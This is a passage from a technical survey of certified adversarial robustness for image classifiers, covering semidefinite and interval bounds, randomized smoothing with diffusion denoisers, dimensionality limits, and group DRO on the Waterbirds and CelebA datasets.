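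These certificates can also be useful after training, when the correct label is unknown. If a certificate proves that the network predicts the same label for every image within ε of the input, then the input cannot be a correctly classified image that was altered by at most ε to cause a misclassification. This check catches every such alteration but also raises some false alarms.

The main drawback was training time, which was about five hours on one graphics processor, between 100 and 1,000 times as long as ordinary training. Computing the bounds takes one pass through the network for every input dimension and further passes for every unit that could change phase.

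### A semidefinite bound

Raghunathan and colleagues worked at the same time on networks with a single hidden layer. Let f be the margin of a wrong label over the right one, so that an attack succeeds if it makes f positive. Changing each pixel by at most ε can raise f by no more than ε times the largest gradient anywhere in the permitted region, measured by the sum of its absolute entries. For a hidden layer with weights W and output weights v, the gradient depends on the image only through the slopes s of the units, each between 0 and 1. That gives

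$$f(\tilde x) - f(x) \;\le\; \epsilon\,\max_{s,\,t}\;\sum_{i,j} v_i\, s_i\, W_{ij}\, t_j$$

where each entry of t lies between −1 and 1 and supplies the sign for one of the absolute values. The maximum is itself hard to compute. It resembles MAXCUT, the NP-hard problem of dividing a graph's nodes into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them, and Raghunathan and colleagues borrowed a well-known approximation to that problem. After rescaling s to run from −1 to 1, they put 1, t and s into a single vector y. The objective depends only on products of pairs of its entries, so they replaced the table of products yyᵀ with any positive semidefinite matrix P (a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalue) whose diagonal entries are at most 1:

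$$f(\tilde x) - f(x) \;\le\; \tfrac{\epsilon}{4}\,\max_{P}\;\sum_{i,j} M_{ij}\,P_{ij}$$

Here M is a matrix built from the weights. Finding the best P is a semidefinite program, which is convex. The program doesn't depend on the image, so one solution per pair of labels works for the whole dataset. Solving it at every training step would still take too long, so the method again uses the dual, where the main computation is finding the largest eigenvalue of a matrix. Training optimizes the dual variables along with the weights, which also produces a valid certificate.

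With 500 hidden units, the method gave a certified error of 35% on MNIST at ε = 0.1 and an error of 4.2% on unaltered images. Wong and Kolter's certified error was much lower, at 5.82%, but their network was deeper and convolutional. Raghunathan and colleagues also compared the two methods on one architecture. The network trained on the semidefinite bound had a certified error of 35% by that bound and 99% by the linear-programming bound. The network trained on the linear-programming bound had a certified error of 26% by that bound and 93% by the semidefinite one. Under PGD attack, the two networks had error rates of only 15% and 22% respectively, so both resisted the attack fairly well, even though each bound certified few images on the network that had not been trained with it.

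A second paper by the same three researchers, *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (2018), proposed a tighter relaxation for ReLU networks of any depth. The relaxation gave meaningful guarantees on three networks trained without it. *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, 2020) studied a version of the attack problem with a least-squares objective. Under mild assumptions, the relaxation is exact for networks with one hidden layer, but it is usually conservative for networks with several.

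### Interval bound propagation

Gowal and colleagues, at DeepMind, went back to the crudest bound of all. Interval bound propagation (IBP) describes the possible inputs to a layer by a centre μ and a radius r for each coordinate. A linear layer with weights W and biases b transforms them by

$$\mu' = W\mu + b,\qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU is increasing, so applying it to the two ends of each interval is enough. The whole calculation costs about as much as two ordinary passes through the network. The formula for r′ also shows where the bound is weak: absolute values cannot cancel, so any cancellation between positive and negative weights is lost, as in the worked example.

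At the output, the program assembles the worst scores that the intervals allow, with the right label at its lower limit and every other label at its upper limit. Call these ẑ, and let z be the scores for the unaltered image. The training loss mixes the two:

$$L = \kappa\,\ell(z,y) + (1-\kappa)\,\ell(\hat z,y)$$

This loss made training unstable when used naively. Gowal and colleagues therefore began with κ = 1 and ε = 0, which is ordinary training, then slowly lowered κ to ½ and raised ε to its target. They also merged the last linear layer with the comparison between labels, so that the bound accounts for any cancellation there.

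For MNIST and CIFAR-10, the low cost let them train networks with up to 230,000 hidden units and 17 million parameters. Their network for shrunken ImageNet photographs had 1.8 million hidden units. For their small network on MNIST, one pass through the training data took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 with IBP, 8.5 with adversarial training and two minutes with a faster version of Wong and Kolter's method. The certified errors were also lower than earlier ones at most perturbation sizes:

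| Training bound | Dataset | ε | Hidden units | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite | MNIST | 0.1 | 500 | 35% |
| Linear programming | MNIST | 0.1 | about 4,800 | 5.82% |
| IBP | MNIST | 0.1 | up to 230,000 | 2.23% |
| IBP | MNIST | 0.3 | up to 230,000 | 8.05% |
| IBP | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | up to 230,000 | 67.96% |

For the final figures, Gowal and colleagues used a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming, with a ten-minute limit per image and a linear-programming bound as a fallback. They counted an image as an error if neither method produced a proof. The complete verifier lowered the certified error only slightly compared with interval bounds alone, from 8.21% to 8.05% on MNIST at ε = 0.3 and from 68.44% to 67.96% on CIFAR-10. On a toy problem, the intervals were very loose at the start of training but tightened around the true set of outputs as the network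 adapted to the bound.

### The convex relaxation barrier

In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) tested how much more could be proved about a given network by computing a better relaxation. They showed that a large family of methods, including interval bounds, CROWN and Wong and Kolter's dual, relax each unit separately, and that none can beat the linear program with the full triangle for every ReLU. Under mild conditions the dual of that program has the same best value, so solving it instead doesn't help.

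To test how good that limit is, they solved the linear programs exactly for networks of several sizes on MNIST and CIFAR-10, some with ordinary and some with robust training. Each network needs a great many linear programs, because the limits l and u of every unit in the later layers require separate ones. The experiments used more than 22 years of processor time. The exact solutions certified only slightly larger perturbations than Wong and Kolter's quick bound. The smallest perturbation with which PGD fooled a network was still 1.5 to 5 times the largest size that the proof could rule out. A weak attack could in principle explain this gap, but where they had a complete verifier's results, a comparison of error rates also showed that the relaxation fell well short.

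The barrier applies only to methods that enclose one unit at a time and use only its summed input. It does not limit semidefinite relaxations or branch and bound. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) overcame it with a tighter enclosure of single units, and its fast algorithm proved more than the best method subject to the barrier could. Other researchers enclosed several units jointly, which is enough in the worked example because a joint enclosure of both units retains the fact that their outputs are equal.

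Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, proved that even the best possible joint enclosure of all the units in a layer can be wrong by an arbitrarily large amount. In their example, the first layers map the inputs to a set that includes the points (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not the midpoint (1, 1), which any convex enclosure must include. The remaining layers compute the distance to that midpoint, |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|. This distance is at least 1 for every real input, but the relaxation cannot prove that it is above 0. Dividing the inputs into suitable pieces or rewriting the network with extra units removes the problem, but treating any fixed number of layers together does not. Some splitting into cases therefore seems hard to avoid for a network that someone else has trained.

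### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

The success of IBP was puzzling because nearly every rival bound was tighter, and earlier work had suggested that better certified accuracy would need relaxations that took more computation. IBP succeeded partly because it takes little computation, which let Gowal and colleagues train larger networks and do more tuning. A tighter bound can also be harder to optimize with gradient descent.

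*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) attributes this to two properties of the bounds. Continuity means that a small change in the weights doesn't make the bound jump, and sensitivity is how sharply the bound responds to such a change. The paper measured both on MNIST networks. CROWN's bounds had more jumps than those of other relaxations because the slope of its lower line switches abruptly. If a unit's input lies between −1 and 0.99, CROWN uses the slope 0, but if the upper limit rises to 1.01, it uses the slope 1. Training moves these limits constantly, so the loss can jump from one step to the next. DeepZ, which uses parallel lines like those in the worked example, has no jumps, but it was highly sensitive from very early in training, which makes a gradient reliable only for tiny steps. Interval bounds are loose but continuous, because they are made of sums, absolute values and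 maxima.

The paradox does not extend to small perturbations, for which Gowal and colleagues found Wong and Kolter's tighter method generally more effective than IBP. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255, the tighter method beat IBP. A relaxation that trains badly may also be the right one for checking the finished network. At 2/255, the complete verifier cut the IBP network's certified error from 55.88% to 49.98%, a far bigger improvement than at the larger radius.

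### The cost in accuracy

Gowal and colleagues could guarantee the right answer for only 32% of the CIFAR-10 test images, a certified error of 67.96%. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network classified 45.8% correctly under attack at the same perturbation size, but without proof. The certified network, a large IBP model, was also weaker against attacks. It classified 39.9% of images correctly after 20 steps of PGD, compared with 47.0% for the best adversarially trained network then known.

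Training for provable robustness also lowered accuracy on unaltered images. When Gowal and colleagues trained the same architectures with IBP and with adversarial training for ε = 8/255, the IBP networks resisted PGD better but made more errors on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes, Wong and Kolter's training at ε = 0.1 raised the error on unaltered images from 9.36% to 21.73%. On ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, IBP at ε = 1/255 raised that error from 48.84% to 84.04%, with a certified error of 93.87%. The certified error was better than the 99.9% expected from random guessing among the 1,000 labels, but the classifier was too inaccurate to be useful.

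Some of the lost accuracy on clean inputs comes from robustness itself, since adversarial training also lowers it. Training against the bound probably lowers it further, because a network that must avoid cancellation between its weights, or keep most of its units either active or inactive under every allowed perturbation, can represent fewer functions well.

Another group of methods avoids relaxing the units by limiting how fast the network's output can change. When the input to a 1-Lipschitz network changes, the output moves no further than the input did, measured in Euclidean (ℓ₂) distance. If the correct label's score leads the next highest by m, no perturbation shorter than m/√2 can change the prediction, so certification requires only one ordinary forward pass. These networks are hard to train because gradients tend to shrink as they pass back through the layers unless each layer preserves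 their length exactly. Singla, Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100*, developed layers that do this and added a reward for large margins. On CIFAR-10, they raised certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255 by 5.81 percentage points over earlier methods, while ordinary accuracy fell by 0.29 points.

These results can't be compared directly with IBP's. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and a perturbation of length 108/255 spread evenly over them changes each by only about 2 on the 0-to-255 scale, but it can instead change a few pixels by much more. The Lipschitz methods also didn't solve the problem of scale. The survey *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) lists over a dozen kinds of verification that give deterministic guarantees, but only one had reached full ImageNet, and it covers only perturbations measured by the sum of the absolute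 changes to the pixels. The other methods that worked at that scale gave guarantees that hold only with high probability.

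## ImageNet: certificates from random noise

ImageNet contains over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. In early 2019 nobody had shown that bounding a network layer by layer could certify a useful classifier for it at full resolution. Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the layers. It adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs an ordinary classifier on each copy and returns the label with the most votes. A small change to the input changes the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so it can change only a limited share of the votes and cannot overturn a large enough lead.

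Let f be the ordinary classifier, called the base classifier, and let η be Gaussian noise that alters every colour value independently with standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier g is

$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c}\; \mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

The certificates apply to g. The base classifier may have as many adversarial examples as any other network.

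### An argument borrowed from privacy

The first guarantee for such a classifier came from differential privacy, a theory about how to publish results from a database without exposing anyone's record. A private algorithm adds enough noise that changing one record barely changes the probability of any output. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, treated an image as the database and its pixels as the records. Suppose a randomised network A assigns each label a score between 0 and 1. It is private if, for any two images x and x′ within the permitted distance and any set S of outputs,

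$$\mathbb{P}(A(x)\in S) \;\le\; e^{\gamma}\,\mathbb{P}(A(x')\in S) + \beta$$

where smaller values of γ and β mean stronger privacy. The same inequality then holds for each label's average score. An attack can therefore lower the average score of the winning label k to (E[A_k] − β)/e^γ at worst, and raise that of another label i to e^γ E[A_i] + β at most. The winner cannot change if

$$\mathbb{E}[A_k(x)] \;>\; e^{2\gamma}\max_{i\ne k}\mathbb{E}[A_i(x)] + (1+e^{\gamma})\,\beta$$

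Any further computation on the output of a private algorithm is also private. The noise can therefore be added near the start of the network, and the rest of the network can have any structure. Lecuyer and colleagues added the noise in a small autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, and placed it in front of Google's Inception-v3 classifier. The result was the first certified classifier for ImageNet. Its certified accuracy was 60% for perturbations of Euclidean length up to 0.1, with colour values on a scale from 0 to 1, and the noise lowered ordinary accuracy by 8.5 percentage points. A perturbation of length 0.1 could change a single colour value by about 25 steps out of 255.

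### The largest radius that the votes allow

The privacy argument gives a weaker guarantee than it could. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) found the exact limit. Suppose there are two labels, the winner gets a share p of the votes at x, and an adversary moves the input by δ. Many base classifiers would produce the share p at x, but the shares they give that label at x + δ can differ widely. If even the lowest of those shares is more than half, the adversary's change does not alter the prediction.

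The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about deciding which of two distributions produced a sample, identifies the least favourable classifier. The two distributions here are the noise clouds around x and x + δ. To do the most damage, the classifier should award the label to points that are common in the first cloud and rare in the second. For a point z, the ratio of the two densities is

$$\frac{\mu_{x+\delta}(z)}{\mu_x(z)} = \exp\!\left(\frac{2\,\delta^{\top}(z-x)-\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

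This ratio depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ. The worst classifier therefore splits the space with a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. To give the label a share p at x, the boundary must lie at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Moving the input towards the boundary by δ reduces the label's share to

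$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

which stays above one half as long as

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2 \;<\; R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the radius R is 0.64. For the same noise and votes, the privacy condition above proves stability only up to a radius of about 0.2. With more than two labels, R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), where p is the winner's share of the votes and q is the runner-up's. In practice, Cohen and colleagues assume that the runner-up got all the remaining votes, so q = 1 − p and the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

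The theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier's size, structure or training. It is also tight, meaning that no larger radius can be certified from the vote shares alone. For any δ longer than R, the flat-boundary classifier would produce the same votes at x but a different answer at x + δ. A real network is unlikely to be this worst case, and its smoothed version may well be stable beyond R.

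### Counting the votes

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so the program estimates it. Cohen and colleagues first classify 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label. They then classify 100,000 fresh copies and compute a lower confidence bound on p that has at most a 0.1% chance of exceeding the true value. If the bound is above one half, the program puts it into the formula for R; otherwise it abstains. When 90,000 of the 100,000 copies agree, the bound is about 0.897, and using it instead of 0.9 reduces the radius only from 0.64 to 0.63.

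Sampling matters much more for large radii. If all n copies agree, the best available lower bound on p, with error rate α, is α^(1/n), so the radius cannot exceed

$$R_{\max} = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\alpha^{1/n}\big)$$

With n = 100,000, α = 0.001 and σ = 0.5, the lower bound on p is at most 0.99993, so the maximum certified radius is about 3.8σ, or 1.9. This limit holds even for a classifier that gives every image the same label and is therefore stable at any distance. Raising it to 5σ would take about 24 million noisy copies of each image.

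These guarantees are probabilistic, so they are weaker than the deterministic ones for MNIST and CIFAR-10. Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being false. Cohen and colleagues certified 500 ImageNet photographs, so the expected number of false certificates per run was at most 0.5. The uncertainty comes from the program's random sampling, and the operator can reduce it by drawing more samples.

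The program used in practice also only estimates g's output. It might classify just 100 copies and abstain if the vote is close. A perturbation inside the certified radius can't change the true majority, but it can bring the majority close to one half, where the program will often abstain. An attacker may therefore be able to stop the system from answering without contradicting the certificate.

### Results and costs on ImageNet

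Cohen and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on noisy images because ordinary training would not have prepared it for noise. With σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier had 49% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 and 67% accuracy on unaltered images. More noise allows larger radii but obscures more of the image. With σ = 1, certified accuracy at radius 3 was 12%, and accuracy on unaltered images fell to 44%. A perturbation of length 1 could change one colour value by the full 255 steps, 100 values by 25 steps each, or 1,000 values by 8 steps each.

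Each ImageNet certificate took 110 seconds on one graphics processor. Prediction is faster because finding the most common class takes fewer votes than proving that it leads by a large margin. With 100 noisy copies of an image, a prediction took 0.15 seconds and accuracy was 65%, though the program abstained on 12% of the images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%.

Smoothing also did well on CIFAR-10, where it could be compared with deterministic methods. With the same small network, it certified more images than a later version of Wong and Kolter's method at all but the smallest radii, and a larger network widened the lead. Cohen and colleagues attribute this to certified training driving many of a network's weights to zero. A smoothed network has no such constraint, because the proof does not depend on its weights.

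### Removing the noise before classifying

The noise that makes certification possible also makes the images harder to recognise. One remedy is to put a denoiser, a network that removes noise, in front of the classifier. The theorem still applies because it allows any base classifier, and the two networks together count as one. If the denoiser makes mistakes, the winning class's vote share and the certified radius shrink, but the certificate remains valid.

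Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, took the denoiser from an image generator. Diffusion models generate pictures by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step, so their developers train them on images with every level of noise. Step t of that training uses an image scaled by √α_t with noise of variance 1 − α_t. To match the noise level σ that smoothing requires, one picks the step where

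$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\alpha_t}$$

and scales the noisy image by √α_t. One pass through the diffusion model then gives an estimate of the clean image, which goes to an ordinary classifier. Neither model needs any retraining.

Carlini and colleagues found that a single denoising pass worked better than the usual many steps. Each of those steps adds fresh noise, and the model fills in details that may belong to a different object. A single pass gives a blurrier image that is closer to the original. It also helped that diffusion models are trained on a wide range of noise levels. In a test on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, accuracy on unaltered images was 72.3% with a denoiser trained on the full range and 60.1% with one trained only at that noise level.

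The ImageNet experiments combined a diffusion model of 552 million parameters with a classifier of 305 million. The table gives certified accuracy, with accuracy on unaltered images in brackets where available. "Best earlier result" is the highest certified accuracy at each radius among several earlier methods that train the base classifier specifically for smoothing.

| Radius | Lecuyer and colleagues | Cohen and colleagues | Best earlier result | Carlini and colleagues |
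|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16% (33%) | 49% (67%) | 57% | 71.1% (82.8%) |
| 1.0 | – | 37% (57%) | 44.6% | 54.3% (77.1%) |
| 1.5 | – | 29% (57%) | 39.8% | 38.1% (77.1%) |
| 2.0 | – | 19% (44%) | 30.4% | 29.5% (60.0%) |
| 3.0 | – | 12% (44%) | 23.4% | 13.1% (60.0%) |

(Cohen and colleagues' own table attributes the 19% at radius 2 to σ = 0.5. That noise level cannot certify beyond 1.9, so the figure must belong to the model with σ = 1, and Carlini and colleagues list it with that model's 44%.)

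The denoiser was clearly ahead up to radius 1. In Carlini and colleagues' own table, a rival method is slightly ahead from radius 1.5 and far ahead at 3, although they claim a lead up to 2. They suspect the diffusion model adds content that wasn't in the photograph when the noise is heavy. Their smaller sample of 10,000 noisy copies of each ImageNet photograph probably hurt as well. At the usual error rate, certifying a radius of 3 with σ = 1 requires that at most three of those copies get a different label.

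Extra data accounted for only part of the gain. The ImageNet classifier was trained on more images than competing classifiers, but on CIFAR-10, a denoiser and classifier trained on that dataset alone reached 63.8% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 after some fine-tuning, compared with 60.4% for the best earlier method without extra data.

But certification became much slower. Denoising and classifying one ImageNet image took 1.5 seconds, on a faster processor than Cohen and colleagues had used. At that rate, a certificate based on 10,000 copies takes over four hours. Later work has looked for better denoising within the same framework. For example, *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) returns to differential privacy to obtain guarantees for denoisers that adapt to the input over many steps.

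### Small changes to every pixel

All these radii measure Euclidean length. The standard test in earlier work was the maximum norm, which lets an attacker change every colour value by up to ε. Changing d values by ε each gives a perturbation of length ε√d, so a Euclidean radius R guarantees stability in the maximum norm only up to

$$\varepsilon = \frac{R}{\sqrt{d}}$$

An ImageNet photograph of the usual size has d = 150,528 colour values, and √d is about 388. A radius of 0.5 therefore covers changes of up to a third of one step on the 0-to-255 scale in every colour value. Covering the 8 steps standard for CIFAR-10 would require a radius of about 12. With 100,000 samples, certifying that radius requires noise with a standard deviation of at least 3.2, more than three times the brightness range.

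*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) showed that, for the maximum norm, no noise drawn independently from the same distribution for each colour value can avoid the factor of √d. The proof uses a base classifier that depends only on the sum of all the colour values. Raising every value by ε moves the sum by εd, while the noise spreads it over a range of about σ√d. Once ε is larger than roughly σ/√d, the shift exceeds this spread and the label changes.

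Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, proved a broader limit that holds even if the noise distribution varies from image to image. Their proof assumes only that some classifier can still tell distant images apart under the noise. Under that assumption, any scheme that relies on vote shares alone can certify a maximum-norm radius of at most a constant divided by √d, and Gaussian noise already matches this bound apart from the constant. The shape of the noise matters for other norms. When the sum of the absolute changes limits the attacker, uniform noise certified 49% of ImageNet images at radius 1, against 40% for the earlier method.

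A program might get around the limit by collecting more information about the base classifier than its vote shares, though one method that did so was 100 times slower. The theorem also concerns only two classes, and Yang and colleagues leave open whether a method that used all the classes jointly could do better. Existing methods compare only the top two classes, so the limit applies to them.

Cohen and colleagues argued that larger images should tolerate more noise, because averaging neighbouring pixels cancels much of it. If σ could grow in proportion to √d, the maximum-norm radius would not shrink as images got larger. Kumar and colleagues found some support for this with CIFAR-10, where higher-resolution versions of the images had larger certified radii, even in the maximum norm. But the advantage largely disappeared when they compared CIFAR-10 with ImageNet at the same σ. People use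 high-resolution images for harder tasks, which need the extra detail that averaging would remove.

There is no such penalty for Euclidean perturbations. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) quotes a bound on the Euclidean radius that is the product of 1/√d and the radius of a ball that holds a given share of the noise. For Gaussian noise with a fixed σ, the ball's radius grows in proportion to √d, which cancels the factor of 1/√d.

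### A misleading average

Researchers often summarise a smoothed classifier by its average certified radius over the test set, counting misclassified images as zero. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that the field should stop using this metric. A classifier that always answers "cat" is right on only a tenth of CIFAR-10, but no perturbation can change its answer on those images, so its true average radius is infinite.

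The measure also rewards progress on easy images. With σ = 0.5, raising an image's vote share from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 0.38 to its radius. Raising another image's share from 0.45 to 0.55 turns a wrong answer into a right one but adds only 0.06. Sun and colleagues found that training methods had improved the average while making classifiers less robust on hard images. They reached the best average radius yet on CIFAR-10 by concentrating on easy images and discarding hard ones. They recommend reporting the distribution of vote shares instead. Reporting certified accuracy at several radii, as in the table above, also avoids the worst of the problem, because a very large radius on one image can't make up for failure on another.

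### Do small perturbations describe real attackers?

Even with better noise and better statistics, the choice of uncertainty set would remain open to dispute. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for realistic situations in which an attacker must keep an altered image indistinguishable from a particular original, and found no compelling example. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over, and someone uploading a pirated film can crop or recolour it as long as people will still watch it. Even a small sticker falls far outside the certified range. Turning a white patch of 10 by 10 pixels black changes 300 colour values by 1 each, a perturbation of length about 17, while the largest radius in the table is 3.

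An attacker who can use any misclassified photograph can submit unaltered ones until the system gets one wrong. Smoothing makes this attack easier because it lowers accuracy on unaltered photographs. The classifier that Carlini and colleagues used is 88.6% accurate on its own and 82.8% accurate with the lightest noise they tried, so its error rate rises from 11.4% to 17.2%.

Certified stability can also be a mistake. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, altered MNIST digits within the certified limit so that people saw a different digit. The certified classifiers kept their original answers, as guaranteed, and were now wrong. Certified accuracy counts these cases as successes because it assumes that the true label is the same everywhere within the radius. This specification is faulty, like the one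 for ACAS Xu, but here the network satisfies it, so the verifier finds no violation. The objection is strongest for large perturbations of simple images. A change of length 0.5 to an ImageNet photograph is very unlikely to turn one object into another.

In the position paper *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue that a certificate describes the input that reaches the system, and the system cannot detect whether someone has already altered it. An attacker who makes a larger change can push an image well into the wrong class, where the wrong answer also receives a certificate. A small radius does not prove an attack, because unaltered but difficult images have small radii too. Cullen and colleagues also warn that users may read "guaranteed" as meaning more than the mathematics proves, and that practitioners have no clear criteria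 for choosing between certification schemes.

Two years earlier, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) had made the case for continuing to work on certification in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* They defend stability under small perturbations as a minimum requirement for security-critical uses, and argue that only certification can end the cycle of defences and stronger attacks. They also argue that accuracy and provable robustness may not be fundamentally opposed. The rise in certified accuracy from 49% to 71.1% at radius 0.5, along with higher accuracy on unaltered images, supports the last point.

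Their idea of a minimum requirement is easier to defend than the claim that certificates provide security, and is compatible with most of the critics' arguments. A classifier that fails under invisible changes has a defect, and a certificate can rule that defect out for a given image. Whether removing it makes a system safer depends on what else an attacker can do. If an attacker can cover a sign more easily than compute a perturbation, the money is probably better spent on recognising covered signs.

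## Waterbirds: the worst case over groups and distributions

A classifier can fail even if nobody tampers with its inputs, because the mix of inputs it meets in use may differ from the mix in its training data. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset to study this problem. They pasted birds cut from photographs onto new backgrounds. A network has to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear against an ocean or a lake, and 95% of the landbirds against a forest.

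The bird and the background together define four groups. Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, list how many training images each group has, though they seem to have swapped the two kinds of bird. With the labels that Sagawa and colleagues use, the counts are:

| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1,057 | 56 |
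| Landbirds | 184 | 3,498 |

A network that classified these images by background alone would get 95% of them right and every image in the two small groups wrong. The link between bird and background is a spurious correlation, a pattern that holds for most of the training data but may not hold elsewhere.

### Group DRO

Sagawa and colleagues wanted a network that would work for any mix of the four groups. Their uncertainty set contains every distribution that one can make by mixing the group distributions P_g with weights q_g that add up to 1. The worst case over this infinite set is easy to find:

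$$\max_{q}\;\sum_{g} q_g\,\mathbb{E}_{P_g}\big[\ell(\theta;x,y)\big] \;=\; \max_{g}\;\mathbb{E}_{P_g}\big[\ell(\theta;x,y)\big]$$

A weighted average of the group losses is largest when all the weight is on the worst group, and it then equals that group's loss. Group DRO trains the network to minimise this maximum. Training requires a group label for every image, but the trained network can classify new images without one.

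The training procedure keeps a current weight for each group and repeats three steps:

1. Draw a training example from a randomly chosen group g and compute its loss ℓ.
2. Multiply q_g by exp(ηℓ), where η is a step size, and rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Update the network with a gradient step on this example, scaled by q_g.

With η = 0.1, an example with a loss of 1 raises its group's weight by about 10% before rescaling, while one with a loss of 0.1 raises it by 1%. Training therefore concentrates on whichever group currently has a high loss. Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which picked the group with the worst average loss at each step, was unstable in some settings. For convex losses, they proved that the gap between their method's worst-case loss and the lowest achievable one shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T steps. Neural networks have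 non-convex losses, so this guarantee does not cover them. The procedure takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

A simpler approach is to give the rare groups a larger fixed weight. If the loss is convex, some fixed weights lead to the group DRO solution, but finding them is as hard as solving the original problem. For non-convex losses, such weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues constructed an example with two data points and a single parameter, where every choice of weights produces a model with a worst-case loss of 1.0, while minimising the maximum loss directly gives 0.6.

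### When a network fits all its training data

Sagawa and colleagues took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and trained it further on Waterbirds. They varied the regularisation, which limits how closely a network can fit its training data, for example by penalising large weights or stopping training early. The table shows test accuracy in per cent, with the average weighted by the group sizes in the training set.

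| Training | ERM, average | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard regularisation | 97.3 | 60.0 | 97.4 | 76.9 |
| Weight penalty 10,000 times larger | 95.7 | 21.3 | 96.6 | 84.6 |
| Early stopping, after one pass | 93.8 | 6.7 | 93.2 | 86.0 |

With standard regularisation, both networks classified every training image correctly. When a network does that with near-total confidence, its loss is close to zero in every group. It is then nearly optimal for both ERM, which minimises the average loss, and group DRO, which minimises the largest group loss. Changing the objective therefore leaves the optimiser almost nothing to improve, even though the network has memorised the 56 waterbirds on land without learning to recognise new ones.

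On CelebA, where the network classifies celebrity photographs by hair colour, both methods had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% under standard regularisation. The smallest group, blond men, has 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. On Waterbirds, group DRO was 17 points ahead, although Sagawa and colleagues describe the two methods as performing similarly. Such a gap is possible because many different networks fit the same training data perfectly, and two training procedures can reach different ones.

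With strong regularisation, the network cannot fit the training data perfectly. Under ERM, the remaining errors fall where they raise the average loss least. With the larger penalty, ERM classified only 35.7% of the worst training group correctly, compared with 97.5% for group DRO. Regularisation also brings training and test accuracy closer together, so group DRO's advantage carries over to new images.

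The smallest group still had a gap of 15.4 points between training and test accuracy, compared with 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant they tuned. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land, so training gives more weight to the small group. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, and average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

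These are measured accuracies with no certificate. The uncertainty set is also narrow, since it contains new proportions of the four groups but no new backgrounds, such as snow. Group DRO can tolerate some mistakes in defining the groups. In one CelebA experiment, the researchers replaced the attribute "male" with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy over the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% for Group DRO with the right attribute and 37.8% for ERM.

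### Groups that nobody has labelled

Many services don't record which group each user belongs to. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, give the example of a speech recogniser that works well on average but badly for people with a minority accent. Its developers may not know their users' accents, or even which accents to look for, but they can still bound the loss of every group above a certain size.

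Suppose that 90% of people have a loss of 0.1 and 10% have a loss of 0.6. The average loss is 0.15. The worst-off fifth consists of the 10% with a loss of 0.6 and an equal number with a loss of 0.1, so its average loss is 0.35. No group containing at least a fifth of the people can therefore have an average loss above 0.35, however the group is defined.

For a minimum share α, one can compute the worst case without sorting people into groups:

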